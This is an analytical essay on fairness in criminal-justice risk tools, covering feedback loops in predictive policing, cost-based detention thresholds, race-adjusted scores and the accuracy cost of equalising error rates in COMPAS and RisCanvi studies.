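The best-known models of runaway feedback concern police patrols. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. If officers find crime where they go and add it to the records, the software may keep sending them to the same places.

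Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback between patrols and crime records with a single officer and two districts. Each day the officer goes to one district, with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. The officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a day in the first district and an 11 per cent chance in the second. The officer eventually spends nearly every day in the second district, although matching patrols to crime would mean spending only 52 per cent of days there. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends heavily on the number of crimes on record at the start.

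The runaway depends on three assumptions:

- The only crimes on record are those that officers find themselves, so a district without patrols adds nothing.
- Nobody corrects the records for how often officers visit each district.
- Future patrols depend only on the number of recorded crimes.

Patrols can also take a very long time to concentrate in one district. If each district started with 100 recorded crimes, the one with less crime would still get about 40 per cent of patrols after another 16,000 crimes had been recorded. Patrols concentrate faster when crime rates differ more and older records count for less. Using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two districts. Nearly all patrols ended up in one district, although it had only 57 per cent of the crime.

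Crime reports from residents make the allocation of patrols much more accurate. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model's formula gives the first district 46 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 48. In simulations with wider differences in crime between districts, reports reduced the error but did not remove it. In the model, discarding some of the crimes officers find can remove the error. If officers visit a district on 90 per cent of days, the software discards 90 per cent of the crimes they find there.

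Runaway feedback depends on crimes that only the police discover, so it is more likely for drug offences than for robbery, which usually has a victim who can report it. Lum and Isaac, whose earlier work inspired the model, simulated drug policing in Oakland and found that predictive policing software repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods. The evidence of racial distortion is also strongest for drug arrests. If patrols concentrate in a neighbourhood, its residents will be arrested more often for drug offences, and a court's risk tool will count those arrests.

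A court tool does not produce its own data in the same way. An officer who visits a district can find a crime there, but a court that detains a defendant prevents any re-arrest in the community, so it never learns whether the score was right. A mistaken score may therefore go uncorrected, but detention does not appear to confirm it. Ensign and colleagues suggest only that tools for predicting re-arrest "may" share some of the same problems. Researchers would have to follow defendants from one score through detention to the next score to demonstrate a loop, and neither Ensign and colleagues nor Laufer did so.

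### Mayson's argument about prediction

Mayson argues that the main problem is prediction itself, and compares it to a mirror that reflects an unequal society. Anyone who predicts must assume that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will assign them a higher risk. Removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting the results, will either leave the disparity in place or make the prediction less accurate.

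The right response depends on why the arrest records are unequal. If unequal policing has distorted them, designers should predict a different outcome, because they rarely know how large the distortion is and so cannot subtract it. Mayson would have them predict serious crime instead of "any arrest". If the records are too poor even for that, courts should not use them to justify detention. But if rates of serious crime really do differ, perhaps because of segregation and poverty, no change to the data will make the predictions equal.

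This argument is convincing but incomplete. A prediction can carry an existing gap forward without widening it, as in Laufer's basic urn model. A feedback loop arises when a court responds to the prediction in a way that raises later risk. The choice of which outcome to predict also matters more than the phrase "prediction itself" suggests, because arrest records mismeasure drug crime and violent crime in different ways.

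Civil-rights groups have urged courts to abandon risk tools. Mayson replies that judges predict from the same past. Without a score, they still consider criminal history and may add prejudices that nobody can inspect, while researchers can at least test a published formula. Mayson admits that the evidence that tools are more accurate is not conclusive. In one study, people with no training predicted re-arrest almost as well as COMPAS. A tool can also repeat one mistake in every courtroom, and a judge who has already counted a defendant's record may count it again by relying on the score. Mayson's reply shows that removing a tool does not remove the inequality, but it does not show that a particular tool improves on a particular court's judges.

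### Responding to risk with support

Mayson mainly proposes changing what happens after a high score. Courts would normally offer help with housing, work, education or treatment, and reserve detention for people who pose an acute threat. The groups that most often receive high scores would then benefit from them. If the help worked, it would also reduce later arrests and so lower people's next scores.

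Mayson's chief example is a court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving federal prison with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask participants what they need, and volunteers help them find jobs, restore driving licences and deal with old fines. Over 11 years, 15 per cent of participants were re-arrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people outside the programme. Mayson, who once volunteered there, does not say how the comparison group was chosen. People who join may be more determined to stay out of trouble, so the programme's effect could be much smaller than this difference.

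Support can also fail in practice. Focused deterrence is a policing strategy in which police are meant to offer social services to the people most likely to be involved in violence, and to threaten them with harsher punishment if they offend. Mayson notes that the services tend to disappear while the threats remain. Label bias would also matter under a system of support, but low scores would cause the harm. People in a city like Memphis, where most assaults do not lead to an arrest, could miss out on help because their records understated their risk.

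## Do uneven costs justify equal error rates or different thresholds?

Even if a court responds to most high risk scores with support, as Mayson proposes, it still has to decide how much risk justifies detention. If a mistaken detention does more harm in a deprived community, the court has a reason to require a higher risk before detaining someone from there, though nobody has yet measured this difference in harm well. This reasoning supports different thresholds, but it supports equal error rates only if the thresholds that fit the harms also happen to equalise the error rates.

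### The cost-based threshold

Suppose a defendant has a probability r of re-arrest if released. Write cFP for the harm of a false positive and cFN for the harm of a false negative, each compared with the right decision about the same person. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − r, so its expected harm is (1 − r) × cFP. Release is a mistake with probability r, so its expected harm is r × cFN. Detention does less expected harm when r × cFN is greater than (1 − r) × cFP, which means when

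r > cFP/(cFP + cFN)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly detaining somebody is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing somebody, as in Blackstone's maxim, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a simpler version for bail, in which the threshold is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what a detention costs, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50 per cent. The two formulas agree. Let d be the cost of a detention and b the cost of a crime. A false positive costs d. A false negative costs b − d, because preventing the crime would have required a detention. The threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs, which is d/b.

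When these costs are the same for everyone, one threshold for all groups does the most good, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They also proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each group. Any rule without thresholds releases some people while detaining others at lower risk. The court could instead release the lower-risk people and detain a larger number of the higher-risk ones, which would prevent more crime with the same number of false positives. The mathematics still works if costs vary from person to person, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that these individual costs are hard to estimate.

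### An example with two groups

Suppose a court knows the risk of each of 2,000 defendants exactly.

| Risk of re-arrest | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 40% | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 80% | 400 | 100 |

If the court released everyone, 600 people in A and 400 in B would be re-arrested. With equal harms and a threshold of 50 per cent, the court detains 700 people from A, including 200 of the 400 who would not have been re-arrested (50 per cent). It detains 300 people from B, including 100 of the 600 who would not have been re-arrested (16.7 per cent). In the next table the harms vary, and any harm not listed is 1 unit.

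| Harms | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| False positives 2 units in A | 67% | 50% | 20% | 16.7% |
| False positives 5 units in A | 83% | 50% | 0% | 16.7% |
| False positives 2 units in B | 50% | 67% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Both errors 2 units in A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |

Doubling the harm of a false positive in A brings the false positive rates in A and B close together. The false negative rates also become close, at 47 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) proposes a tolerance, such as five percentage points, instead of exact equality, and these gaps would fall within it.

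The error rates nearly match only by coincidence. A's rate would be 20 per cent if a false positive there did between 1.5 and 4 times as much harm, and above 4 times the court would detain nobody in A. To make both error rates exactly equal when the harm is doubled, the court would also have to detain one in nine of the people in B whose risk is 40 per cent, although B's threshold is 50 per cent. If false positives are worse in B, the right thresholds widen the gap in error rates. If deprivation doubles the harm of both errors in A, A's threshold stays the same. Uneven costs can therefore justify group-specific thresholds, but there is no general reason why these should equalise error rates.

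Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated detention thresholds for Broward County, assuming that preventing one violent crime is worth four detentions. On that assumption, the threshold is a 25 per cent risk for everyone. The best way to equalise false positive rates is to set it at 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The article prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its own discussion makes clear.) Uneven harm alone would justify those separate thresholds if detaining a Black defendant did about 1.8 times as much harm as detaining a white defendant, but no study has produced such an estimate.

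Someone who wants to equalise burdens rather than minimise total harm should not want equal error rates here either. According to *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), the usual parity measures follow from equal expected benefits only if each outcome is worth the same to members of every group. If a false positive does 2 units of harm in group A and 1 in group B, a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both would impose an average harm of 0.4 units on people in A who are not re-arrested and 0.2 units on those in B. To equalise the burden, A's rate would have to be half of B's.

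### Long on thresholds and concentrated harm

Long reaches a similar conclusion by assigning a value to each of the four outcomes, including the two correct ones. Anyone who sets a threshold is judging how bad each mistake is. If false positives are worse for members of one group, a higher threshold for that group can be justified and even necessary. Long sees many reasons to believe that detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. This extra harm would justify a higher threshold just as well if the groups had the same base rate.

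On this account, requiring equal false positive rates supports a plausible change in Broward County, but for the wrong reasons. The group with the higher base rate there is also the disadvantaged one. Where the two do not coincide, as in the scheme that pays people at high risk of re-arrest, equalising the rates hurts the people it was meant to help.

Long makes one exception. If many people in a community are jailed without need, each further false positive may do more harm than the last. Suppose a false negative does 1 unit of harm and a false positive does 1 unit plus twice the group's false positive rate, which makes 2 units when the rate is 50 per cent and 1.4 when it is 20 per cent. In group A, the total harm would be 500 units if the court detained everyone with a risk of 60 per cent or more (200 false positives at 2 units each, plus 100 false negatives), and 392 if it detained only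 those at 80 per cent. In group B the totals would be 333 and 341, so the court should raise its threshold in A but not in B.

The argument from costs comes closest to ProPublica's position in this case. The harm depends on the false positive rate in the same way in both groups, and the higher rate in A is itself the reason for a higher threshold there. Even so, the best false positive rates are similar but not equal, at 20 and 16.7 per cent.

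The false positive rate is also a poor measure of what a community loses. In the earlier example of North and South, extra drug arrests lowered North's rate even though the court wrongly detained just as many people. A neighbourhood's loss depends on how many of its residents are detained, which the rate doesn't measure because it divides by defendants. Long's exception would be more convincing if it referred to detentions per resident.

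### Huq's reasons for setting false positive rates aside

Detentions per resident would include correct detentions, which Huq thinks should count because families and neighbours suffer from those too. Huq has three further reasons for ignoring false positive rates. First, American law already tolerates many false positives. Second, as Northpointe also argued, an official deciding on bail cannot know which defendants are false positives. Third, when groups differ in risk, a court has to accept either unequal false positive rates or unequal thresholds. Pointing to the unequal rates doesn't show that they are worse than unequal thresholds.

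The threshold depends heavily on whether deprivation also increases the harm of correct detentions. Suppose detention does 1 unit of harm and a crime does 2, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If deprivation doubles the harm of detention only when the detention is a mistake, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. If it doubles the harm for everyone the court detains, the threshold, d/b, rises to 2/2, or 100 per cent, and detaining even someone certain to be re-arrested would do no net good.

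To find the right threshold for Black defendants, Huq imagines raising it gradually from zero. At first the court detains many people whose risk is so low that detention does more harm than good. The court should stop raising the threshold when the next detention would do Black residents as much harm as it prevents. Because the side effects on Black families are larger, that point comes at a higher risk than for white defendants. Huq adds that a machine-learning system with good data on all these harms might arrive at two thresholds even if nobody programmed it to consider race.

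Huq would still use one threshold for serious violence, where the side effects are tiny compared with the crime. The formula does not quite support this. Suppose detaining a white defendant costs 11 units and detaining a Black defendant costs 15, including side effects. For a crime that does 20 units of harm, the thresholds are 55 and 75 per cent. For one that does 200 units, they are 5.5 and 7.5 per cent. The difference is smaller in percentage points, but the threshold for Black defendants is still 36 per cent higher. Serious violence before trial is rare, so the risk for many defendants could fall between these two thresholds.

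Risk tools estimate the danger of releasing people but not the harm of detaining them. Huq accepts that measuring this harm would be a huge task, and suspects that courts already detain too many people because they underestimate it. Reducing detention overall may therefore matter more than setting two thresholds accurately.

### Costs that arrive later

Huq also co-wrote the 2017 proof that a single threshold is best, and later stressed that it covers only immediate costs and benefits. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when decisions change the people they affect. In its example, a bank makes the most money at first by lending to everyone above a break-even chance of repayment. A fairer policy lends to some people below that point in a disadvantaged group and loses money on them. But a loan may pay for training and raise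 a borrower's income, so the fairer policy can eventually be better for the bank as well.

If fairness means helping the worst-off group without refusing more people in any other group, the main condition is that accepting an applicant at the break-even point makes that person less costly to the bank later than refusing them would. For a court, the equivalent condition is that releasing a defendant at the threshold leads to a lower later risk than detaining them. The Philadelphia and Miami figures fit this condition, since detention raised the chance of an arrest after the case ended by 12 percentage points. This gives courts a reason to count later arrests among the harms of detention, which would raise the detention threshold for everybody. It would justify different thresholds only if the effect were larger in some groups.

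Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a decision-maker judged on accuracy can appear to improve because applicants' prospects have worsened. Similarly, a court's predictions would become more accurate if detention made more defendants certain to be re-arrested, even though it had made their lives worse.

### Proposals to lower Black defendants' scores

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang 2022) goes further than Long or Huq. It starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that equality is about how people stand towards one another, not about equal shares of goods. To relate as equals, people must be able to meet their basic needs, work and cooperate with others, and take part in public life as citizens. Pretrial detention threatens all of this. It exposes people to assault and illness, disrupts their jobs, in practice often stops them voting, and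 marks them as criminals before any conviction. Where many residents are already in jail, it also weakens the networks through which their neighbours find work.

Zhang concludes that, where courts use pretrial risk tools at all, the fairest version would slightly lower the scores of Black defendants. The adjustment is meant to limit the damage of detention rather than correct the prediction, so it would apply even if arrest data were free of racial bias. On this view, even a court that knew exactly who would be re-arrested should release some Black defendants who would commit minor crimes. But the cost formula supports release whenever detention does more harm than the crime it would prevent, which could easily be true of shoplifting by a defendant of any race.

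Zhang leaves the size of the reduction to each jurisdiction. Any choice implies a view about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, because lowering a group's scores has the same effect as raising its threshold. A court that normally detains people above 50 per cent and takes 15 points off A's scores is applying a threshold of 65 per cent to A. That threshold is right if a false positive in A does about 1.9 times as much harm as a false negative.

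More false negatives mean more crime before trial. Zhang replies that mistaken detention also causes crime, though later, and that most new offences by released defendants are not violent. In Washington, D.C., only 1 per cent of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial. Leniency would have to stop if it made residents substantially less safe. The Washington figure supports Zhang's reply less than it seems to, because it covers only people whom courts already release. Lower scores would free people whom courts would otherwise have detained, and they would probably be more dangerous on average.

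Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, applies a similar idea to sentencing, modelled on university admissions. Race would be a "plus factor" towards a lower score, and the tool would give less weight to facts strongly correlated with race but unrelated to the defendant's criminal activity. Designers could reduce the adjustment if racial bias in criminal justice declined. Humerick also suggests milder steps, such as giving low scores more weight than high ones at sentencing, and testing tools on every racial group. The developers of the LSI-R, a widely used tool, first tested it on mostly white Canadian offenders.

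Humerick wants this adjustment to produce equal error rates, and estimates that it could help about 10 per cent of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data. These are the 384 people who were not re-arrested and would not have received a higher-risk score if the Black false positive rate had matched the white one. But no tool can identify them in advance, so lower scores would also go to people who were later re-arrested. The proposal also combines two aims that can conflict. The size of an adjustment for past injustice should depend on how much injustice there was, but the size needed to equalise error rates depends on how risk is distributed in each group. Humerick acknowledged political and legal obstacles in 2020, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against the admissions policies that served as the model.

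### Rights against needless detention

All these calculations treat wrongful detention as a harm of a certain size. Long notes that it arguably violates a right as well, and that many philosophers would object to a court that added rights violations to other harms and minimised the total. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, take judging by outcomes seriously but raise further difficulties: outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and somebody has to decide whose losses count and how to add them up.

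Some writers think the right supports equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes equal false positive rates as "the fairness that due process cares about" in decisions about detention. But its worked example equalises the rates by lowering the threshold for the group with fewer false positives. A court could do something similar in the example of A and B by detaining everyone in B with a risk of 40 per cent or more. B's false positive rate would rise from 16.7 to 46.7 per cent, nearly level with A's 50. The court would wrongly detain 180 more people from B without making anyone in A better off.

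A right against needless detention cannot require that, but it could require a high minimum threshold for everyone, whatever the costs of crime. If the court detained only people with a risk of 80 per cent, wrongful detentions would fall from 200 to 80 in A and from 100 to 20 in B. A's false positive rate would rise from three times B's to six times, so the groups would look more unequal by ProPublica's measure even though the right protected far more people.

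### Race as a stand-in for deprivation

If deprivation is what makes detention more harmful, a threshold based on race will often be wrong for the individual defendant. Suppose a false positive does 2 units of harm to a deprived defendant and 1 unit to anyone else, and a false negative does 1 unit. The right thresholds are 67 per cent for deprived defendants and 50 per cent for the rest. Suppose also that 60 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of white defendants are deprived, at every level of risk. A court that knows defendants' race but not whether they are deprived has to use the average harm of a false positive in each group, 1.6 and 1.3 units, which gives thresholds of 62 and 57 per cent.

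Among people with a risk of 60 per cent, this court releases every Black defendant and detains every white one. It should have detained the 40 per cent of Black defendants who are not deprived and released the 30 per cent of white defendants who are deprived. Huq allows in a footnote that dividing people by social and economic position might sometimes have much the same effect as dividing them by race. Zhang says the adjustment should depend on incarceration rates in each city and might apply to other communities.

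Some of the harm depends on race itself. If each detention strengthens a public belief that Black people are criminals, that belief also affects Black people who are not poor, and a measure of income would miss this. Zhang's argument about stigma and Eidelson's about visible patterns both depend on such harms, so race would be a reasonable basis for the part of the adjustment meant to address them. For lost wages and lost homes, a court would do better to ask defendants about their circumstances. The same facts could then count both for and against detention, since unemployment can raise a person's risk score and would now also raise the threshold.

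### Treating equally risky people differently

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single threshold partly because it holds everyone to the same standard. When false positives do twice as much harm in A as in B, the court releases 300 people from A with a risk of 60 per cent and detains 200 people from B with the same risk, who could reasonably ask why they are treated differently.

If two defendants pose the same risk, a good reason to detain only one would be that detention would hurt that defendant less. The two then differ in a way that matters, just as two patients with the same illness may need different treatment if a drug is more dangerous to one of them. It is a worse reason that members of the defendant's group suffer less on average, because this defendant may be an exception. Zhang accepts that lower scores for Black defendants treat outwardly similar people differently, and replies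 that the aim is a just outcome, not an identical procedure. That defends the policy as a whole, but a defendant detained under it has still been denied release for the sake of a social goal.

The question is even harder if the extra harm falls on other people. Long asks whether a court may detain irritating people more readily because others would miss them less. If that seems wrong, perhaps courts should count only harm to the defendant, but that would exclude harm to families and neighbours, which is much of the case for treating communities differently. If courts count all harm to others, they could detain a person who lives alone but release a parent who poses the same risk. Long also mentions a middle position, which counts effects on other people only if those people belong to the defendant's own group. This fits Huq's test, but it makes a defendant's liberty depend partly on the race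 of the people who would miss them.

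## What does equalising error rates cost, and who bears it?

A legislature could require equal error rates even if uneven harm does not justify them. Courts would then have to change some defendants' risk labels, and some of the new labels would be wrong. In 2017 Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equal false positive rates in Broward County would lead to 7 per cent more violent re-arrests among released defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that such estimates exaggerate the loss in public safety because arrests are a biased record of crime. The loss also depends on how good the tool was to begin with, since designers can sometimes narrow the gap in error rates without making the tool much less accurate.

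### Three ways to equalise error rates

A designer can change the data, the training or the final labels. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* lists several ways to change the data: removing race and anything strongly correlated with it, altering some recorded outcomes, or giving more weight to certain cases, such as those of Black defendants who were not re-arrested. These techniques mostly aim at statistical parity, which means labelling the same share of each group high-risk. They do not guarantee equal error rates, so the designer still has to check the errors.

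Ordinary training minimises errors. To narrow the gap in false positive rates between groups, a designer can add a penalty for it. Suppose one model is wrong 30 per cent of the time with a 20-point gap, and another is wrong 32 per cent of the time with a 5-point gap. If each point of gap counts as much as 0.1 points of error, the totals are 32 and 32.5, and the first model is chosen because its total is lower. At 0.2 points, the totals are 34 and 33, and the second is chosen. In setting the penalty, the designer therefore judges how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

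The third approach leaves the tool alone and changes its labels. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published the standard method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). To set it up, a court needs only the labels, race and outcomes of past defendants, so it could adjust COMPAS without knowing the secret formula. The steps are:

1. Calculate the false positive rate and true positive rate for each group.
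2. Work out which other pairs of rates each group could have if the court changed some labels by lot. Moving a random tenth of the people labelled high-risk to low risk, for example, cuts both rates by a tenth.
3. Find the pairs of rates that both groups could reach.
4. Choose the pair with the least harmful errors.
5. Apply each group's lottery to new defendants.

With ProPublica's counts, and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, the best shared pair is a false positive rate of 38 per cent and a true positive rate of 62 per cent. The court would reach it by making these changes:

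| Defendants | Change | Labels corrected | Labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 316 move from higher risk to low risk | 117 | 199 |
| White | 311 move from low risk to higher risk | 90 | 221 |

Accuracy would drop from 65.1 to 61.6 per cent. Part of the burden would fall on the 221 white defendants newly mislabelled as higher risk, and part on anyone harmed by the 199 Black defendants newly mislabelled as low risk, if that label led to their release.

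A lottery among everyone with the same label is wasteful because a Black defendant with a score of 10 is as likely to move to low risk as one with a score of 5. The full method can use all ten scores, and each possible cutoff gives its own pair of error rates. It can therefore mostly change the labels of people near the cutoff, which usually loses less accuracy.

### The 2017 estimate

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained a model to estimate each person's chance of arrest for a violent offence within two years, using every available feature except race. Given one person with a violent re-arrest and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the person who was re-arrested 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for COMPAS.

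They then imagined a court that always detained 30 per cent of defendants, the share who scored 5 or more on COMPAS. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent re-arrest, it would detain 32 per cent of Black and 14 per cent of white defendants. For each of three fairness requirements, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violence while keeping detention at 30 per cent. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

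| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Rise in violent re-arrests among released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of each race detained | 17% | 9% |
| Same false positive rate for each race | 14% | 7% |
| Same share of each race detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, equalising false positive rates would mean detaining 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 higher-risk ones. In similar Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were re-arrested for a violent offence. Combined with the detention figures above, these rates imply that roughly 60 of the 700 people released under a single threshold would be re-arrested for a violent offence. A 7 per cent rise would add only about four people to that number.

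The shift between groups is larger than that net figure. Equal false positive rates require a higher threshold for Black defendants and a lower one for white defendants, so the 42 people released would be Black and the 42 detained in their place would be white. If the average risk were 28 per cent among those released and 18 per cent among those detained, there would be about 12 more violent re-arrests of Black defendants and about 8 fewer of white defendants. Since most violence occurs within racial groups, Black residents would probably suffer more violence and white residents less. Black families and neighbourhoods would also have 42 fewer members in jail.

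The estimate depends on keeping the detention rate at 30 per cent, which forces the court to detain one more white defendant for every Black defendant it releases. A court could instead raise the threshold for Black defendants and leave the threshold for white defendants unchanged. It would then detain nobody new, and any harm to public safety would come entirely from the extra releases. The two-year follow-up is longer than most pretrial periods, so the effect before trial would probably be smaller. The estimate also covers only immediate effects and leaves out any later crime that detention causes.

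### The reply from Cofone and Khern-am-nuai

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim that race causes higher COMPAS scores, that common prediction models worsen the racial gap, and that fairness constraints need not make predictions of violent offending less accurate.

For the first claim, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used ProPublica's raw file of 60,789 scores and compared Black people with similar people of other races. One method weights people so that the groups match. If Black defendants are younger on average, for example, it counts young Black defendants less and young defendants of other races more. Another pairs similar people and drops those without a match. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data into small groups of similar people and compares the races within each. They interpret the estimates, which range from 12 to 19 per cent, as the amount by which race raises a Black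 person's score.

That interpretation requires the comparison to hold constant everything else that affects the score. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no count of earlier arrests or convictions. In a sample of male Broward defendants in Jabri's *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (2019), Black men averaged 4.4 prior offences and white men 2.2. Some or all of the supposed effect of race could therefore come from differences in criminal record.

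To test whether models worsen the racial gap, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression, a common type of prediction model, on the COMPAS scores. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk category in the original scores, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the model was trained to reproduce COMPAS scores, not to predict re-arrest, and a model that gives everyone their most likely label tends to exaggerate differences. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another had high scores, a model with no other information would label everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second. The result is a useful warning about training one tool on another's scores, but it doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerated the racial gap in the arrests it was designed to predict.

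Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained models with two fairness constraints, statistical parity and equal error rates, and compared the models' labels with re-arrest records for 1,244 people. In the article's tables, a low-risk label counts as the positive result, so "false negatives" are people the model wrongly labelled high-risk. The table below adds together the article's counts for Black people and everyone else.

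| Model | Labelled high-risk | Of these, not re-arrested | Re-arrested but labelled low-risk | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, first test | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
| Statistical parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Most accurate, second test | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| Constrained towards equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

The model with statistical parity treated the races alike mainly because it labelled 98 per cent of people low-risk. It was only slightly more accurate than labelling everyone low-risk, which would have been right 64.5 per cent of the time.

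The other constraint supports their case better, since it reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from 17 to 5 points, but the gap in false negative rates fell only from 26 to 21. Black people who were not re-arrested were still almost three times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk. Much of the apparent gain in equality came from halving the number of high-risk labels, and giving fewer of these labels would also reduce false positives in a model with no fairness constraint.

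### Do the two studies measure the same cost?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed and counted violent re-arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai let the number of high-risk labels fall and counted re-arrests for any crime. The first study therefore estimates what a court loses by detaining different people, while the second mixes that loss with the effect of detaining fewer. Among people who were re-arrested, the model constrained towards equal error rates labelled 110 more as low-risk. Many of these 110 may have been arrested for minor offences, so this number cannot replace the first study's estimate of violence.

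Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main objection would apply to both sets of figures. They argue that courts want to prevent violent offending, and that a less accurate prediction of arrest may be no worse at predicting offending. Suppose a Black defendant has a 30 per cent risk of arrest and a white defendant a 20 per cent risk. If police arrest 75 per cent of offenders like the Black defendant and 50 per cent of offenders like the white defendant, both have a 40 per cent chance of offending, and treating them alike would correct a mistake. But if police arrest the same share in both cases, a court that treats them alike ignores a real difference in their risk of offending.

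The argument assumes that arrest records exaggerate the racial gap in offending, and that the constraint corrects for no more than that exaggeration. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could overcorrect, and they have no direct measure of offending to check this. The first assumption is plausible for drug arrests but much less secure for violence, since Fogliato and colleagues found that police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. The objection is therefore stronger against scores that predict any re-arrest than against the 2017 estimate, which used violent arrests. To settle the matter, researchers would have to hold detention constant and measure violent offending without relying on arrests, which the Broward files don't allow.

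Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also ask who should bear the harm from inaccurate predictions. A mortgage lender that approves more applicants loses its own money when they fail to repay. When a court mistakenly detains or releases someone, the harm falls mainly on the defendant or the victim, not on the court. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would make the tools' suppliers liable for some of the harm, to give them a reason to improve the tools.

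### Dropping inputs that add little

A designer can sometimes narrow the gap by leaving out information. Jabri matched the addresses of 4,775 male defendants in Broward County to census data on neighbourhood poverty, education, employment and racial make-up. These variables accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in COMPAS scores that Jabri's model explained, but about a fifth of the average score gap between Black and white men.

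Jabri then used half of the sample to estimate how much the neighbourhood variables contributed to each score, and the other half to test the effect of subtracting that amount. About the same number of men were labelled high-risk before and after the subtraction.

| Measure | COMPAS | Neighbourhood contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
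| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, white men | 54.2% | 49.0% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 29 to 20 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. But the false positive rate rose more for white men who were not re-arrested (5.2 points) than it fell for Black men in the same position (3.2 points).

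COMPAS's formula is secret, so Jabri could not remove an actual input. The neighbourhood variables may partly stand in for things the questionnaire covers, such as whether a defendant's friends have been arrested. Still, the test shows that using information that hardly improves the predictions can seriously disadvantage a group. A designer could repeat the test for every input and drop those that widen the gap without adding much accuracy.

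### Letting the tool use race

Adding information can also help. According to Purves and Davis, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp reported in 2020 that letting a tool use race preserved most of its predictive value while reducing imbalances in error rates. This could work because the same fact may predict re-arrest better in one group than in another. If unstable housing predicted re-arrest for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a tool that ignored race would give housing an average weight and misjudge both groups. A tool that used race could count housing only for white defendants.

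Purves and Davis use an invented example to show how this could change a defendant's risk label. A tool adds two points per drug conviction for white defendants but only one for Black defendants, because police target Black people for drug arrests. Two defendants each have two drug convictions and six points from other factors. The white defendant scores 10 and is labelled high-risk, while the Black defendant scores 8 and is not. The lower weight makes sense if a drug conviction is weaker evidence of future crime for Black defendants. If it is equally strong evidence, the tool is in effect applying a higher threshold to Black defendants.

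In some places, adding race to a model may not improve its predictions much. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their Broward model, it ranked defendants no better. They do not report testing separate weights for each race, which would be closer to what Purves and Davis describe, so the result does not rule out a benefit.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Several models can be about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so a designer can search among them for the one with the smallest gap between groups. Singh and Castillo (2026) tried this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* with RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. RisCanvi predicts whether a released prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years, so it does not rely on arrests alone.

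Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to write a program that identifies who returned to prison. This gave them records of 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as were used to train RisCanvi. They trained a simple points system in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Among models whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of the best, they looked for the smallest gap in either error rate between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They did not compare racial groups.

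On 1,881 releases from 2019, RisCanvi's largest gap was 15 percentage points. Better data and a new points system reduced it to about 6 points, and the search then reduced it to about 5. The search made more difference on the training data.

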